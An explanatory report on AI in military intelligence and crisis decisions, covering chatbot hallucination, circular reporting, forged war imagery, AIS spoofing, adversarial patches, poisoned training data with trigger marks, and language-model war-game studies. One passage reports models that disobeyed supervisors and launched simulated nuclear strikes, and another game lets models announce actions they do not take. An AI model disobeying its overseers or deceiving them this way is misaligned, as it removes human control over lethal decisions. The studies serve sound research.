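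The conclusion requires all four. If they are independent, the probability that all four are true is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41%. On the directive's scale, each inference lies on the border between "likely" and "very likely", but the conclusion is "unlikely". The wording might then change like this:

| Version | Text |
|---|---|
| Analyst's notes | The word is probably "rotor tubes". They are probably for centrifuges. The buyer probably acts for a weapons programme. The container is probably on this ship. |
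| One-sentence summary | The ship is probably carrying centrifuge parts for a nuclear weapons programme. |
| Title of the report | Ship carrying nuclear weapons components |

The title states as fact something that is more likely false than true. The one-sentence summary keeps the word "probably" but is also wrong, because "probably" means 55% to 80% on the directive's scale. A reviewer who checked only whether the summary still had a hedge would have approved it.

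The 41% figure assumes the inferences are independent. The chance that all four hold could be as high as 80% if they tend to be right or wrong together, or as low as 20% if they tend to fail on different occasions. An analyst who doesn't know how they are related should give the range, or at least avoid a precise figure.

Checking the original evidence would help more than polishing the text. If a clean copy of the manifest confirms "rotor tubes", the probability of the conclusion rises to 51%. If the port's loading record also confirms that the container is aboard, it rises to 64%. If the smudged word is "roller" instead of "rotor", the argument fails before anyone has moved a ship.

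Very precise numbers can also hide doubt. HeadTopics' *AI Chatbot Error Nearly Sparked US-China Military Standoff Over Ship* summarises an opinion piece about the night in 2011 when President Barack Obama's advisers disagreed over whether Osama bin Laden was in a compound in Pakistan. The writer imagines an AI system that combines their views into a probability of 63.7%. Obama would have received a more precise answer but lost sight of the disagreement and the assumptions behind it.

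### How one claim seems to confirm itself

In circular reporting, several documents repeat one claim, and the repetition looks like independent confirmation. An analyst's report goes into a database, a second agency repeats it without naming the source, and a third cites them both. An officer who searches the database then finds three reports that agree.

Suppose the officer initially estimates a 10% chance that a ship is carrying weapons parts. A report that the parts are aboard is four times as likely if they are there as if they are not. By Bayes' rule, one such report raises the estimate to 31%, and three independent reports would raise it to 88%. But if all three are based on the same chatbot answer, the estimate should stay at 31%.

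In the CNN passage about the Chinese ship incident that Slashdot reproduces, a single source called the report "entirely false" and added that it almost started a war. The Indian Express and TechRadar's *'It almost started a war'* attribute these remarks to two different people. TechRadar's headline also describes the alleged components as nuclear arms on board. Someone who gathered a dozen such articles would still have only CNN's four anonymous sources, but might think there were more witnesses and a more dangerous cargo.

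Chatbots can make the problem worse. When two reports share the same wording, a reader may notice that one copied the other, but a model that rewrites them removes this clue. A model that later searches the files may list the copies as separate sources. The opinion piece in HeadTopics adds that several agencies may use the same underlying models and overlapping data. If those models share a flaw, the agencies could all reach the same wrong conclusion without reading one another's reports.

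### Measuring the errors

According to The Indian Express, one of CNN's sources said that similar hallucinations had occurred elsewhere in the intelligence community. The published accounts give no error rate, so they don't show whether the error about the Chinese ship was one failure in a hundred reports or one in a million. An error rate from tests on news articles would be a poor substitute, because intelligence files contain partial intercepts, several spellings of the same name, and claims from sources who may be lying.

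An agency could measure all three kinds of error on its own material:

- **Hallucination:** Give the model old files and have reviewers compare every sentence of its draft with the passage it cites. Count the sentences that the passage does not support.
- **Lost doubts:** Ask for summaries of 100 judgements whose likelihood the reviewers already know. Count how many become stronger, become weaker or lose their likelihood altogether.
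- **Circular reporting:** Rewrite one claim in five documents, put them among the files, and ask the model how many independent sources support the claim. The right answer is one.

Human analysts should do the same tasks under the same time limits. A model that adds an unsupported statement to 3% of its reports may be better or much worse than the analysts, depending on how often they do it. The agency also has to repeat the tests when the supplier changes the model, because the old results may no longer apply.

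### How widely the Pentagon uses chatbots, and why

In January 2026 the US defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, released an "Artificial Intelligence Acceleration Strategy". According to a memo announcing it, the department would give leading AI models to its three million civilian and military personnel "at all classification levels". Hegseth spoke of removing bureaucratic barriers and encouraging experiments.

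The department also runs GenAI.mil, which gives its staff access to chatbots. TechRadar reports that more than 1.3 million people used it within five months and entered tens of millions of prompts. Those users would be over two-fifths of the workforce promised access, if everyone in it could use the platform. The average user entered between 15 and 75 prompts in that time, so there were probably many occasional users. Nothing published shows whether the analyst in the Chinese ship case used GenAI.mil.

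Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder* reports that officials familiar with these tools told CNN that different parts of the government use different systems, with no single standard for checking the output. A former senior official described the internal tools as mostly copies of commercial products. Running a model on a classified network can protect secrets but does not by itself make the model's answers more accurate.

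*Un raport generat cu AI a dus SUA aproape de o operațiune*, an account of CNN's article by the Romanian broadcaster Știrile ProTV, reports that some veteran intelligence officials think AI has pushed analysts to produce and share information faster. Several sources thought younger analysts were more likely to trust the tools without enough questioning. Some of these officials nonetheless broadly support military AI.

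Analysts have good reasons to use a chatbot. The United States collects far more intercepts and images than its analysts can review, so a warning can go unread. During the Iran war, AI tools such as Claude sifted data to flag potential targets far faster than people could, according to sources cited in Lyngaas's *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*. A model can also search in many languages, find an older report that contradicts a new one, or list every place where two translations of a message differ, all of which an analyst working alone at night might not have time to do.

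The CIA's earlier systems suggest a sensible way to divide the work between AI and analysts. Fortune (2024) reported that the agency had used AI for translation and to alert analysts during off hours to potentially important developments. The alerts indicated only that there was something to come in and look at. A false alert would waste the analyst's evening. In the Chinese ship case, the chatbot supplied the conclusion itself, and its error reached people who were preparing to act.

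### Checks for the person who receives the report

An officer who receives an alarming report cannot redo all the analysis but can still check it in several ways. The most useful is to look at the original evidence.

1. **Open the original document.** Find the line in the manifest or the intercept that supports the main claim. If the original is on a system you cannot use, telephone someone who can, and ask them to read out the words themselves and not the summary.
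2. **Ask how the analyst used AI.** Find out which documents the model received, what question the analyst asked, and whether anyone compared the draft with the sources. A report in the standard format may give no sign that a chatbot wrote it.
3. **Mark every inference.** Count how many must be true for the conclusion to hold, and ask for the likelihood of each. Four steps at 80% do not make an 80% conclusion.
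4. **Trace each confirmation to its origin.** Count the original observations, however many reports repeat them. If an agency will not reveal its source, ask whether it is the same as the one you already have.
5. **Ask for the most ordinary explanation.** For a suspicious cargo, find out what else the item is used for, and ask a specialist in that item whether the quantity and packaging fit.
6. **Get a fresh reading.** Give the raw material to a qualified analyst without the first report or its conclusion. A second chatbot is a weaker check, because it may share the first one's training data and mistakes.

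## Testing for forged evidence and fooled sensors

Checking the original evidence can catch a chatbot's mistake, but it helps much less if someone has forged the original. An adversary can also fool the sensor that collects the evidence. Either method can create a false alarm or hide a real threat, and a third party could use either one to set two other states against each other.

| Method | What it could falsely show | What it could hide | What tends to expose it |
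|---|---|---|---|
| Forged image, video or audio | A burning ship or a spoken order to attack | Damage or a build-up, behind a picture of an undisturbed site | The file's history, older pictures, the supposed victim |
| False ship position | A warship in another state's waters | A ship that is really elsewhere | A radar or satellite image of the same place and time |
| Interference with satellite navigation | A position far from the true one | A vehicle whose tracker depends on the signal | A position worked out from landmarks or motion sensors |
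| Decoy | A launcher or aircraft that is not there | The real one among the copies | A sensor that measures something the decoy does not imitate |
| Input altered to mislead a classifier | A weapon, where there is a harmless object | A weapon | Another sensor, or a view from a different distance |
| Corrupted training data | A threat, whenever a chosen mark appears | A threat that carries the mark | Records of where the data came from, and tests on separate data |

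### Forged pictures in the Iran war

On 1 March 2026, the second day of the war, Iran's Revolutionary Guards claimed to have hit the aircraft carrier USS Abraham Lincoln with four ballistic missiles. The Whistler's *U.S. Denies Claim Of Missile Strike On Nuclear-Powered Aircraft Carrier* quotes Central Command's reply that the missiles "didn't even come close". Central Command included four photographs of normal work on the flight deck, but AI-generated pictures of the ship on fire still spread online. According to The Decoder's *AI-generated war footage is going viral*, The New York Times counted more than 110 different AI fakes about the war in its first two weeks. Many of them looked like scenes from action films, while real combat footage is usually distant and dark.

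The Tehran Times, a state-aligned newspaper, posted "before" and "after" satellite pictures of an American radar it described as completely destroyed, supposedly at a base in Qatar. Researchers found that someone had used AI to alter a Google Earth image of a base in Bahrain from the year before, according to an AFP report in the Taipei Times. A row of cars was in exactly the same position in the authentic image and the altered one.

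The claim had some basis in fact. Hindustan Times' *AI-modified satellite images spark new wave of misinformation online amid US-Iran war* cites a Financial Times analysis in which genuine Planet Labs satellite images showed damage to the American radar system. An analyst who exposed the forgery and concluded that the radar was unharmed would therefore have been wrong. A claim still needs checking after an image used to support it is found to be forged.

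Another fake satellite image purported to show that American and Israeli jets had bombed the painted outline of an aircraft while Iran moved its real planes elsewhere. The coordinates printed on it were gibberish, and AFP found that it contained SynthID, an invisible watermark that identifies images made with Google's AI. Such a watermark is strong evidence that an image is fake, but its absence means little because a forger can use another tool or no AI at all. One widely watched video of an Israeli F-35 being shot down came from a video game, according to GovCon Wire's *Iran & US Adversaries Using AI-Generated Misinformation to Distort Conflicts*, and a clip of supposed missile damage in Tel Aviv showed an earthquake in Turkey. Software that looks only for signs of AI could correctly pass the earthquake footage as genuine but miss the false caption.

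The forgeries deceived professionals. Der Spiegel removed several pictures from its Iran coverage that were very likely AI-generated, and the problem also affected Die Zeit, Stern and other German newsrooms. The pictures came from an agency called SalamPix and entered German image databases through a French agency, Abaca Press, so editors saw them under the name of an established agency. An Iranian photographer admitted supplying images from a Revolutionary Guards platform without labelling them.

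In August, President Donald Trump shared an AI video of an American attack on Kharg Island that apparently never happened. *Trump Shares AI Video* (Walker, 2026) reports that it was not immediately clear whether he thought the video was real. Iran could see that nobody had bombed the island, but it might still have wondered whether the post announced a coming attack.

No public report appears to link any of these forgeries to a changed military decision. One likely reason is that most of them concerned American ships and bases, and American commanders could ask the crews. A forged picture of an adversary fuelling its missiles would be harder to check, because commanders could not rely on the adversary to answer truthfully. Armed forces also have little reason to publish such mistakes, so the lack of known cases is only weak evidence that forgeries have not affected decisions.

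There is some evidence that deepfakes (AI-generated or altered recordings and images) can fool officers. In a NATO experiment in late 2025, the company Reality Defender inserted deepfakes into realistic scenarios, and even experienced war planners proved susceptible. GovCon Wire's account of the experiment gives no error rates, and Reality Defender sells deepfake-detection software.

Sound is harder for an outsider to judge than a picture because it has no visible details, such as parked cars, to compare. Early in the war, the Chinese company Jing'an Technology released what it claimed was a recording of two American stealth bombers talking to each other, then later deleted it. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Chinese firms market Iran war intelligence ‘exposing’ U.S. forces* reports that American officials doubted such firms could intercept those communications. A recording alone cannot prove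 that the conversation took place. A real radio transmission also has a direction and a strength that analysts can compare across receivers, and an officer who hears an unexpected order in a familiar voice can call the speaker back on a known line.

### Warships that were somewhere else

Most large ships on international voyages must broadcast their identity, position, course and speed by radio through the automatic identification system (AIS), which helps them avoid collisions. Shore stations and satellites collect the broadcasts, and public websites combine them into maps. Warships are exempt, but many broadcast in busy waters.

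On 18 and 19 June 2021, AIS maps showed the British destroyer HMS Defender and the Dutch frigate HNLMS Evertsen leaving Odessa, in Ukraine, and sailing to the Russian naval base at Sevastopol, in occupied Crimea. But witnesses and a live webcam confirmed that both ships were still docked in Odessa. Global Fishing Watch's *Systematic Data Analysis Reveals False Vessel Tracks* found that these false tracks were part of a much wider pattern.

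The investigation began with nine Swedish naval vessels that appeared to be on manoeuvres in February 2021. The Swedish navy confirmed that they were not. Analysts found an unusual pattern in the false messages and searched a global database for it. The pattern appeared in stretches of track from nearly 100 naval vessels, mostly American and European. The analysts then looked for satellite images taken at the reported positions and times, and confirmed false positions for 15 ships from seven countries. The sea at the reported position was empty in every image they found for tracks with the pattern.

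An empty image is evidence that a ship's reported position is false only if the sensor could have detected the ship. A radar image of the supposed position of the American survey vessel Bruce C. Heezen, which is 100 metres long, did not show the ship. It did show two Norwegian trawlers nearby, 35 and 27 metres long, so the sensor would not have missed a ship of the Heezen's size. The ship's genuine signal also reappeared off Virginia four days after the false track had put it in the Baltic, too soon for it to have made the crossing.

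No image was available for most of the suspected tracks. One showed the destroyer USS Roosevelt four nautical miles inside Russian waters near Kaliningrad, where a real visit would probably have caused a public row. Some tracks put NATO ships in waters Russia claims, and others put Russian warships in Ukrainian and Polish waters. Nobody has established who made them. The method may have been simple, since organisers of online sailing races had already fed simulated boats into a public AIS site, apparently without meaning to deceive anyone.

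Four days after the false voyage to Sevastopol, HMS Defender actually sailed through waters off Crimea that Russia claims. Russia said it had fired warning shots and dropped bombs in the ship's path. The destroyer was broadcasting its true position, which created a public record of its course. Global Fishing Watch argues that without this record, a false track could have shown the ship closer to the shore or manoeuvring threateningly. There is no evidence that anyone fired because of a false track. The false positions do not seem to have interfered with collision avoidance at sea, so the risk is greater for analysts ashore and for software that merges AIS with other data and presents the result as one picture.

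A ship can use the same trick to hide. In early 2023, Global Fishing Watch found four tankers broadcasting elaborate false tracks that placed them in the western Black Sea while they were hundreds of miles away.

Interference with satellite navigation can deceive the crew as well. Signals from navigation satellites are very weak when they reach the ground, so a jammer can drown them in noise, and the receiver loses its position. A spoofer sends counterfeit signals, and the receiver calculates a wrong position without raising an alarm. The crew then unknowingly broadcasts that position over AIS. Bergman, in *AIS ship tracking data shows false vessel tracks circling above Point Reyes*, describes ships that appeared to be circling over the Californian coast when they were thousands of miles away, and asks whether the cause was deliberate disruption. A small error near a border is more dangerous,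 because a crew could cross the border and sincerely deny it. Navigators can catch the error by using radar to measure the distance to a known headland, or by checking their position with motion sensors that need no outside signal.

### Decoys, altered inputs and corrupted training data

A decoy imitates what a sensor measures. An inflatable tank has the right shape for a camera but gives off no engine heat, so a heat sensor may expose it unless the maker has added a heater. An altered input targets the classifier itself, using a pattern that a person might ignore but that pushes the program towards the wrong category. In one demonstration, researchers printed a plastic turtle whose markings made a program classify it as a rifle.

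Such attacks work much better on a computer than in the field. *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, a study for RAND by Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues, began with a simple image classifier that was right 73% of the time. By altering the image files, an attacker who knew everything about the program could cut its accuracy to 8%, and one who knew neither its design nor its training data could cut it to 18%.

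The researchers then printed patterned patches, fixed them to a Jeep and filmed it from a drone at heights of up to 400 feet. They gave the attacker every advantage, including full knowledge of the three detection programs. When they added the patches digitally, detection fell to nearly zero. At around 100 feet, the printed patches still caused the programs to detect the Jeep as two separate objects. Higher up, the camera could not resolve the pattern and the effect disappeared. The researchers thought a patch might have to be at least as big as a football field to work at the distance from which military aircraft observe.

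They added that even a patch that worked 99% of the time would not hide a moving vehicle for long. At about 30 video frames a second, a detector that succeeded in one of every 100 frames would still identify the vehicle every 3.3 seconds. That calculation assumes each frame is an independent chance to detect the vehicle, but neighbouring frames look much alike, so the real gaps could be longer.

For radar, the researchers simulated small metal reflectors on top of vehicles. The program's score for finding and correctly identifying the vehicles fell from 57% to 32%, then recovered to 56% after they retrained it on images with reflectors. Real reflectors would also show up as bright spots, which would prompt a closer look. Zhang and colleagues concluded that altered inputs were less of a danger to the US military than academic papers implied, and that combining different kinds of sensor would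 reduce the danger further.

The study tested only attempts to hide something, not decoys, which are more likely to cause a false alarm. But the researchers pointed out that many false detections could keep human reviewers so busy that they would have to ignore the AI system.

An attacker can also corrupt the training data before the classifier is built, by adding altered or wrongly labelled examples. The finished classifier might then treat any truck with a certain roof marking as civilian. It may still pass ordinary tests, because the marking hardly ever appears in them. Kunertova (2026), in *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare*, lists this among the ways to attack military AI, along with blinding or spoofing its sensors. Her study draws on interviews, a workshop and imagined scenarios, so it does not show how often armies have suffered such attacks, although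 jamming has already shaped the fighting in Ukraine.

Kunertova also warns that complex AI systems make foreign interference hard to tell from an ordinary failure. Officers whose classifier suddenly detects nothing might conclude that an enemy has blinded it before an attack, when a software update caused the failure. Before accusing anyone, they should rerun the same data on the previous version of the program.

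### Whether AI helps the hider or the finder

In *Deterrence under Uncertainty* (2023), the RAND researcher Edward Geist argues that AI may help deception more than detection. He challenges an old military hope that enough sensors and computers will show a commander everything on the battlefield.

He argues in part that more data do not help if some of them are false. Lin (2025) explains in *More Data Is Not the Answer*, a review of the book, that an analyst needs a theory of which data to ignore, and cannot get that theory from the data because the data are in doubt. If the theory is wrong, faster computing only produces the wrong conclusion sooner.

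Geist also argues from the theory of computation. If a sensor shows 40 contacts, each of which could be a missile launcher or a decoy, there are more than a trillion possible combinations (2^40), and every extra contact doubles the number. Further observations rule out many combinations but also add to the comparisons needed. Computer scientists class the general problem as "NP-hard", meaning that no known method solves every case quickly. Lin notes that this applies to the worst cases. Ordinary ones may be much easier, and an approximate answer is often good enough. But Geist and Blumenthal (2019) point out in *Military Deception* that approximate methods sometimes give wrong answers, which an adversary could learn to provoke.

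The side hiding its forces also knows which ones are real and can practise deceiving sensors. An army can record its own launchers with every kind of sensor, build decoys, and use AI to improve them until its own detection software can't distinguish them from the real launchers. The side searching for them has only limited data, some of it planted. Geist and Blumenthal imagine "fog of war machines", automated planners that would coordinate these deceptions. ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won* describes how they might direct decoys, generate false radio traffic and move troops when no satellite is overhead.

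Better decoys can make detection software's alerts less reliable even if the software recognises real targets as well as before. In a hypothetical example, an army has 10 launchers and 90 decoys. Its opponent's software recognises 90% of the launchers and mistakes 20% of the decoys for launchers, so it flags 9 launchers and 18 decoys, and one flagged object in three is a real launcher. If improved decoys raise the share mistaken for launchers to 60%, the software flags 9 launchers and 54 decoys, and only one flagged object in seven is real.

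Those who disagree with Geist think forces are becoming harder to hide. Lin quotes Rose Gottemoeller, a former American arms-control negotiator, who fears that sensors everywhere, combined with AI analysis, could expose even mobile missiles and submarines. The researcher James Johnson expects AI to make the hunt for mobile missiles faster and cheaper.

Commercial companies already offer some of this. Before and during the Iran war, the Chinese firm MizarVision used AI to analyse satellite images and other data, apparently including flight and ship signals. Posts credited to the firm tracked the carriers Gerald R. Ford and Abraham Lincoln towards the Middle East and listed the aircraft gathering at bases in Israel, Saudi Arabia and Qatar. Jing'an, the company behind the deleted recording, claimed to have located more than 100 American warships in a few days.

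Some of these claims are probably exaggerated. A person familiar with MizarVision's platform told the Inquirer that it had no real-time access to American satellite images. The firm also claims to have tracked the American build-up months before the capture of Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro, yet analysts say the operation caught Beijing off guard. When reporters asked whether adversaries were passing intelligence to Iran, Hegseth replied that "ultimately we move things around".

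Both sides can be right about different targets. A carrier or a row of aircraft on an open runway is large and hard to disguise, and the events of 2026 support the transparency argument for such targets. They provide little evidence about a truck-mounted missile in a forest full of decoys, where Geist's argument is more convincing. But his argument is still mostly theory. Nobody has shown a working fog-of-war machine, and *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette et al., 2026), a RAND report Geist co-wrote, presents its findings as preliminary.

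Hiding missiles successfully could make nuclear war less likely. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* notes Geist's view that deterrence could hold because an attacker could not be sure of destroying its opponent's missiles. In Schelling's terms, striking first would bring less advantage. But the decoys and false signals that protect those missiles also give opposing analysts more false contacts to explain. Geist and Blumenthal expect a "more jittery world", in which neither side can be sure that the other's openness is genuine.

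### When people doubt true warnings

Once forgeries are common, genuine evidence becomes less useful too. Suppose an officer thinks there is a 5% chance that a ship has been hit, and then sees a picture of it burning. If such a picture would appear after 90% of real hits but only 1% of the time otherwise, the chance rises to 83%. If forgers produce such pictures 60% of the time when the ship has not been hit, the chance rises only to 7%. The officer is right to be sceptical, but will also doubt a genuine photograph from a ship in trouble.

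Rigot and Alimardani (2026) argue in *Generative AI and Atrocity Denial in War* that generative AI lets every side in a war replace documented facts with lasting doubt. Their article opens with the strike on the school at Minab. In 2023, researchers at University College Cork found that some people were dismissing real footage from Ukraine as deepfakes. Admiral Frank Bradley, the head of US Special Operations Command, has voiced a similar worry that military and civilian leaders might lose all confidence in digital information.

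Honest denials are also doubted. Pavithran's *Fact-check* reports that in November, Central Command was again rejecting an Iranian claim of a hit on the Abraham Lincoln, almost nine months after the first such claim. 凤凰网's *美军中央司令部否认伊朗军方有关美军的多项说法* (2026), a Chinese news report, adds Central Command's statement that the carrier had returned safely to the United States the month before. That statement is more useful than the deck photographs of March because people can go and see a ship in port, but they had to take the date of the photographs on trust. A government that expects its denial to be doubted should include something its rival can check.

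Outsiders have also lost some access to the satellite images they use to check evidence. During the war Planet Labs extended its delay on high-resolution images of the region from four days to two weeks, and its competitor Vantor blocked images of American and allied bases. Both companies denied acting on government orders. The restrictions may have protected troops, but such images can also expose forgeries. Vantor's had earlier disproved fake photographs of a fire at Niamey airport, in Niger.

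### The order of checks

1. **Find the origin of the file.** Get the earliest copy, and ask who made it, when, and how it reached you. Search for older copies under other captions and test for watermarks. An agency's name shows who passed a picture on, which may not be who took it.
2. **Compare it with older imagery.** Use pictures from your own archive, not the "before" picture supplied with the claim. Check that the place is the one named, then look for things that should have changed, such as cars and shadows.
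3. **Use a different kind of sensor.** Check a photograph against radar, or an AIS position against a satellite image. Make sure that the second sensor was working and could have detected the object, and that it does not draw on the same data feed. Otherwise it gives no independent confirmation.
4. **Make direct contact.** Call the supposed victim on a line you already know, not on a number in the message. If the other party is an adversary, a hotline may be the only way, and it helps to ask for something you can verify. When the report concerns your own ship or base, make this call first. If nobody answers, keep checking, because jamming can silence an undamaged ship.

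## Choosing a response under time pressure

A commander with a doubtful report of an attack may have to respond before anyone can finish checking it. The commander usually has five choices, and the harm each could cause depends on whether the report is true.

| Choice | If the attack is real | If the report is false |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | The defenders lose time, and perhaps people or weapons | Little or nothing |
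| Seek more information | They lose the time the check takes | The error may come to light before anyone acts |
| Take protective measures | Fewer people and weapons are exposed | Work stops for a while, and the other side may mistake the measures for preparations to attack |
| Warn the other side | The attacker learns what the defenders know | The other side can explain or change course, but it may also take the warning as a threat |
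| Strike | The attack may fail or do less damage | Innocent people die, and the strike may start the war it was meant to prevent |

A commander can combine several of these responses, for instance by sending people to shelters while an officer calls the radar station. Some protective measures are safer than others. Closing an airport threatens nobody, but a rival who saw bomber crews start their engines, as American crews did in June 1980, might wonder whether an attack was coming.

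### When waiting is worth more than acting

If there is no time for a check, the commander can compare the losses from the two possible errors. Let *p* be the probability that the attack is real, *M* the loss from failing to stop a real attack, and *F* the loss from firing by mistake. If firing would stop the attack, it has the lower expected loss when:

*p* > *F* ÷ (*F* + *M*)

If a mistaken shot and a missed attack would be equally bad, the commander should be more than 50% sure that an attack is real before firing. If a mistaken shot would be nine times as bad, the commander should be more than 90% sure.

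Crews often have time for one check. In a hypothetical example, both losses are 100, and a 20-second check gives the right answer nine times in ten. The delay lets one real attack in ten get through even if the crew then fires. The table gives the expected loss for each choice.

| Chance that the attack is real | Fire at once | Hold fire | Check, then follow the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95 | 5 | 10.5 |
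| 30% | 70 | 30 | 12.7 |
| 60% | 40 | 60 | 15.4 |
| 95% | 5 | 95 | 18.6 |

Checking is the best choice when the chance of a real attack is 30% or 60%. At 5% and 95%, the commander is so sure that a check with a 10% error rate should not change the decision, so waiting for it has no benefit. At 60%, checking is worthwhile unless the delay lets more than half of the real attacks through.

Nobody in a control room will know these numbers exactly, but an officer can ask whether the result of a check could change the decision, and how much worse the position will be by the time the result arrives. Waiting does less harm to a government if its nuclear weapons would survive a first strike.

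If responding to a false alarm would be as harmful as ignoring a real attack, checking the warning is most valuable when the odds that it is real are about even, as Stanislav Petrov thought they were during the Soviet false alarm of 1983. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019) points out that the siren and the red screen flashing "launch" got the operators' attention but could also have encouraged them to accept the computer's warning.

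### Flight 752

In the early hours of 8 January 2020, Iran fired ballistic missiles at bases in Iraq that housed American troops, in retaliation for the US killing of General Qasem Soleimani five days earlier. Iranian air-defence crews expected a counterattack. At 06:12, Ukraine International Airlines flight 752 took off from Tehran for Kyiv. Within about three minutes, a Revolutionary Guards unit had fired two missiles at it, and all 176 people on board died.

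Iran denied responsibility for three days. General Amir Ali Hajizadeh, the commander of the Guards' aerospace force, then said that the operator had mistaken the airliner for a cruise missile, could not reach his superiors and had ten seconds to decide. The air defences had also received warnings that cruise missiles were coming.

Iran's civil aviation investigators gave a fuller account in their final 2021 report. The crew had moved the missile unit and failed to realign its radar with north, so the directions it showed were wrong by 107 degrees. The airliner was climbing away from the airport, but to the operator it seemed to be approaching Tehran from the south-west. He tried to report it, but his message did not reach the coordination centre. The procedure required him to hold fire unless ordered to shoot, but he fired less than a minute after first detecting the aircraft.

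Iran, whose forces fired, gave this account and published little of the military evidence behind it. A Canadian government team found no evidence that anyone had planned the attack, but blamed the recklessness of Iranian officials. In 2021, an Ontario judge ruled that the shooting was intentional, in a case Iran did not contest.

If the Iranian account is correct, the rule for a broken connection was sound and the operator did not follow it. He may have thought only about the danger of waiting. Suppose a cruise missile would have killed 20 people and shooting down an airliner would have killed 176. Counting only lives, he should have been about 90% sure that the aircraft was a missile before firing.

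Iranian officials also had several hours in which to close the airport, but they left it open, and other flights left safely that morning. Closing it would have delayed passengers and might have revealed that Iran expected an attack, but it would have kept airliners off the operator's screen. Officials had created much of the danger hours before the operator had to decide within seconds.

Software might have helped by comparing each radar contact with the list of departing flights, but only if it allowed for the misaligned radar. Otherwise it might have found no airliner in the direction the radar showed and labelled flight 752 an unknown aircraft with no flight plan, which would have given the operator another reason to fire.

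### What commanders do with the time AI saves

Armed forces often want AI because it could speed up decisions. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes Joint All-Domain Command and Control, an American programme to connect sensors and commanders across the armed services. Its three stages are "sense", "make sense" and "act". AI would be used mainly in the second, to organise and analyse incoming information so that commanders can decide faster. One of the programme's five lines of work is to integrate nuclear command and control.

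In 2025, Congress's auditor recommended that the Pentagon develop a framework to guide the programme's investments and measure its progress. The programme's aim of speeding up decisions is therefore better documented than any actual gain in speed.

If AI does save time, commanders can use that time in different ways. In a hypothetical example, a missile will land in just over ten minutes. Staff need five minutes to combine the reports, three to check them and two to decide. AI cuts the first step to one minute.

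| | Combining reports | Checking | Deciding | Orders go out after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 5 minutes | 3 minutes | 2 minutes | 10 minutes |
| With AI, and more checking | 1 minute | 7 minutes | 2 minutes | 10 minutes |
| With AI, and earlier action | 1 minute | 3 minutes | 2 minutes | 6 minutes |

The software is the same in the last two rows. With seven minutes for checking, staff may be able to wait until a ground radar should have detected the missile, but with three they may have to rely on the satellite alone. Verifying the AI's summary also uses up the time saved if it takes four minutes. A test of such a system should therefore measure the whole time from the first signal to a checked decision, not just how quickly the software produces an answer.

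Commanders who fear a faster adversary feel pressure to act earlier. If a government thinks its rival could strike in six minutes, an eight-minute check looks useless. The rival can reason the same way, as in the reciprocal fear of surprise attack. Each side can watch the other practise firing quickly, but it can't see how carefully the other checks its warnings. Both may then give up checks they would have kept if they had been sure the other would wait.

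Acting sooner is sometimes right. A crew trying to intercept a real missile may have less than a minute, and a program that gives them ten more seconds could save lives. Earlier detection is better still, because it gives a commander more time without requiring anyone to fire sooner. Acting sooner is most dangerous when the action is an attack on another state.

### Language models in simulated crises

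Staff who are short of time may ask a language model what to do. In 2024, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues published *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, an early test of how such models behave in a crisis. In each game, one of five models controlled eight imaginary nations for 14 simulated days, choosing among 27 actions that ranged from negotiation to nuclear attack. Games began in peace, with an invasion or with a cyberattack, and the researchers ran each model ten times from each starting point.

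Every model escalated at first, sometimes suddenly and unpredictably. GPT-4-Base, the only model not trained further on people's ratings of its answers, escalated most. But Fujimoto and Benz note that peaceful actions were more common than escalation, and that violent or nuclear actions were rare.

*Human vs. Machine* (2024), by Max Lamparth and colleagues, compared language models with 214 national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China that excluded nuclear options. The models broadly agreed with the human teams but could be more aggressive, and their choices depended heavily on changes to the scenario. Both studies used models that are now old, so they show how researchers began to study the problem but are weaker evidence of what a current AI adviser would recommend.

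#### Whether instructions reduce escalation

In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) repeated Rivera's game with Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training. They used only the peaceful start. Each action had a score, from −2 for steps such as opening peace talks to 60 for nuclear escalation.

Researchers tried lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how much a model's output varies, and adding fewer than 50 words to a prompt of about 1,800 words. One addition summarised research on escalation. Another told the model to write a plan that balanced its goals against the risk of unwanted reactions, and a third told it to write down ways to de-escalate. The researchers ran each version ten times.

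| Version | Average score for each nation | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompt, temperature 1.0 | 6.37 | |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | −38% |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | −48% |
| Summary of escalation research | Less than one point lower | −8% |
| Plan that balances goals and risks | 4.61 | −28% |
| Ways to de-escalate | 2.76 | −57% |

With the de-escalation instruction, nuclear actions fell from an average of 0.08 per nation to zero. Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. Their experiment does show that a user with no technical training can change the result, at least with one small model. It also suggests that a different 50-word instruction could make the same model more aggressive.

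The experiment did not measure whether the nations achieved their goals. An instruction to de-escalate may work like raising a radar's alarm threshold, leading the model to miss real attacks. To check this, researchers would have to test the model on both real attacks and false alarms and count its errors on each.

Other results make it harder to rely on instructions. Fujimoto and Benz cite a 2025 study of 12 more recent models by Xu and colleagues, in which some models disobeyed their supervisor's commands and launched simulated nuclear strikes, and better reasoning did not eliminate this behavior.

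The language of a prompt can also affect which response a model recommends. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) gave nine models the same history of a contest between two fictional countries and asked for one decision, on a scale from 0 for passing to 10 for a nuclear launch. According to a later summary in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when prompted to reason in Japanese than in English.

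Several models refused to answer when the researchers asked them directly whether to launch, but all nine answered when the same decision was presented as a move in an academic game. A model's refusal in an ordinary conversation is therefore weak evidence that it would refuse in a planning exercise.

#### Simulated nuclear crises in 2026

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, both sides announced what they intended to do and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

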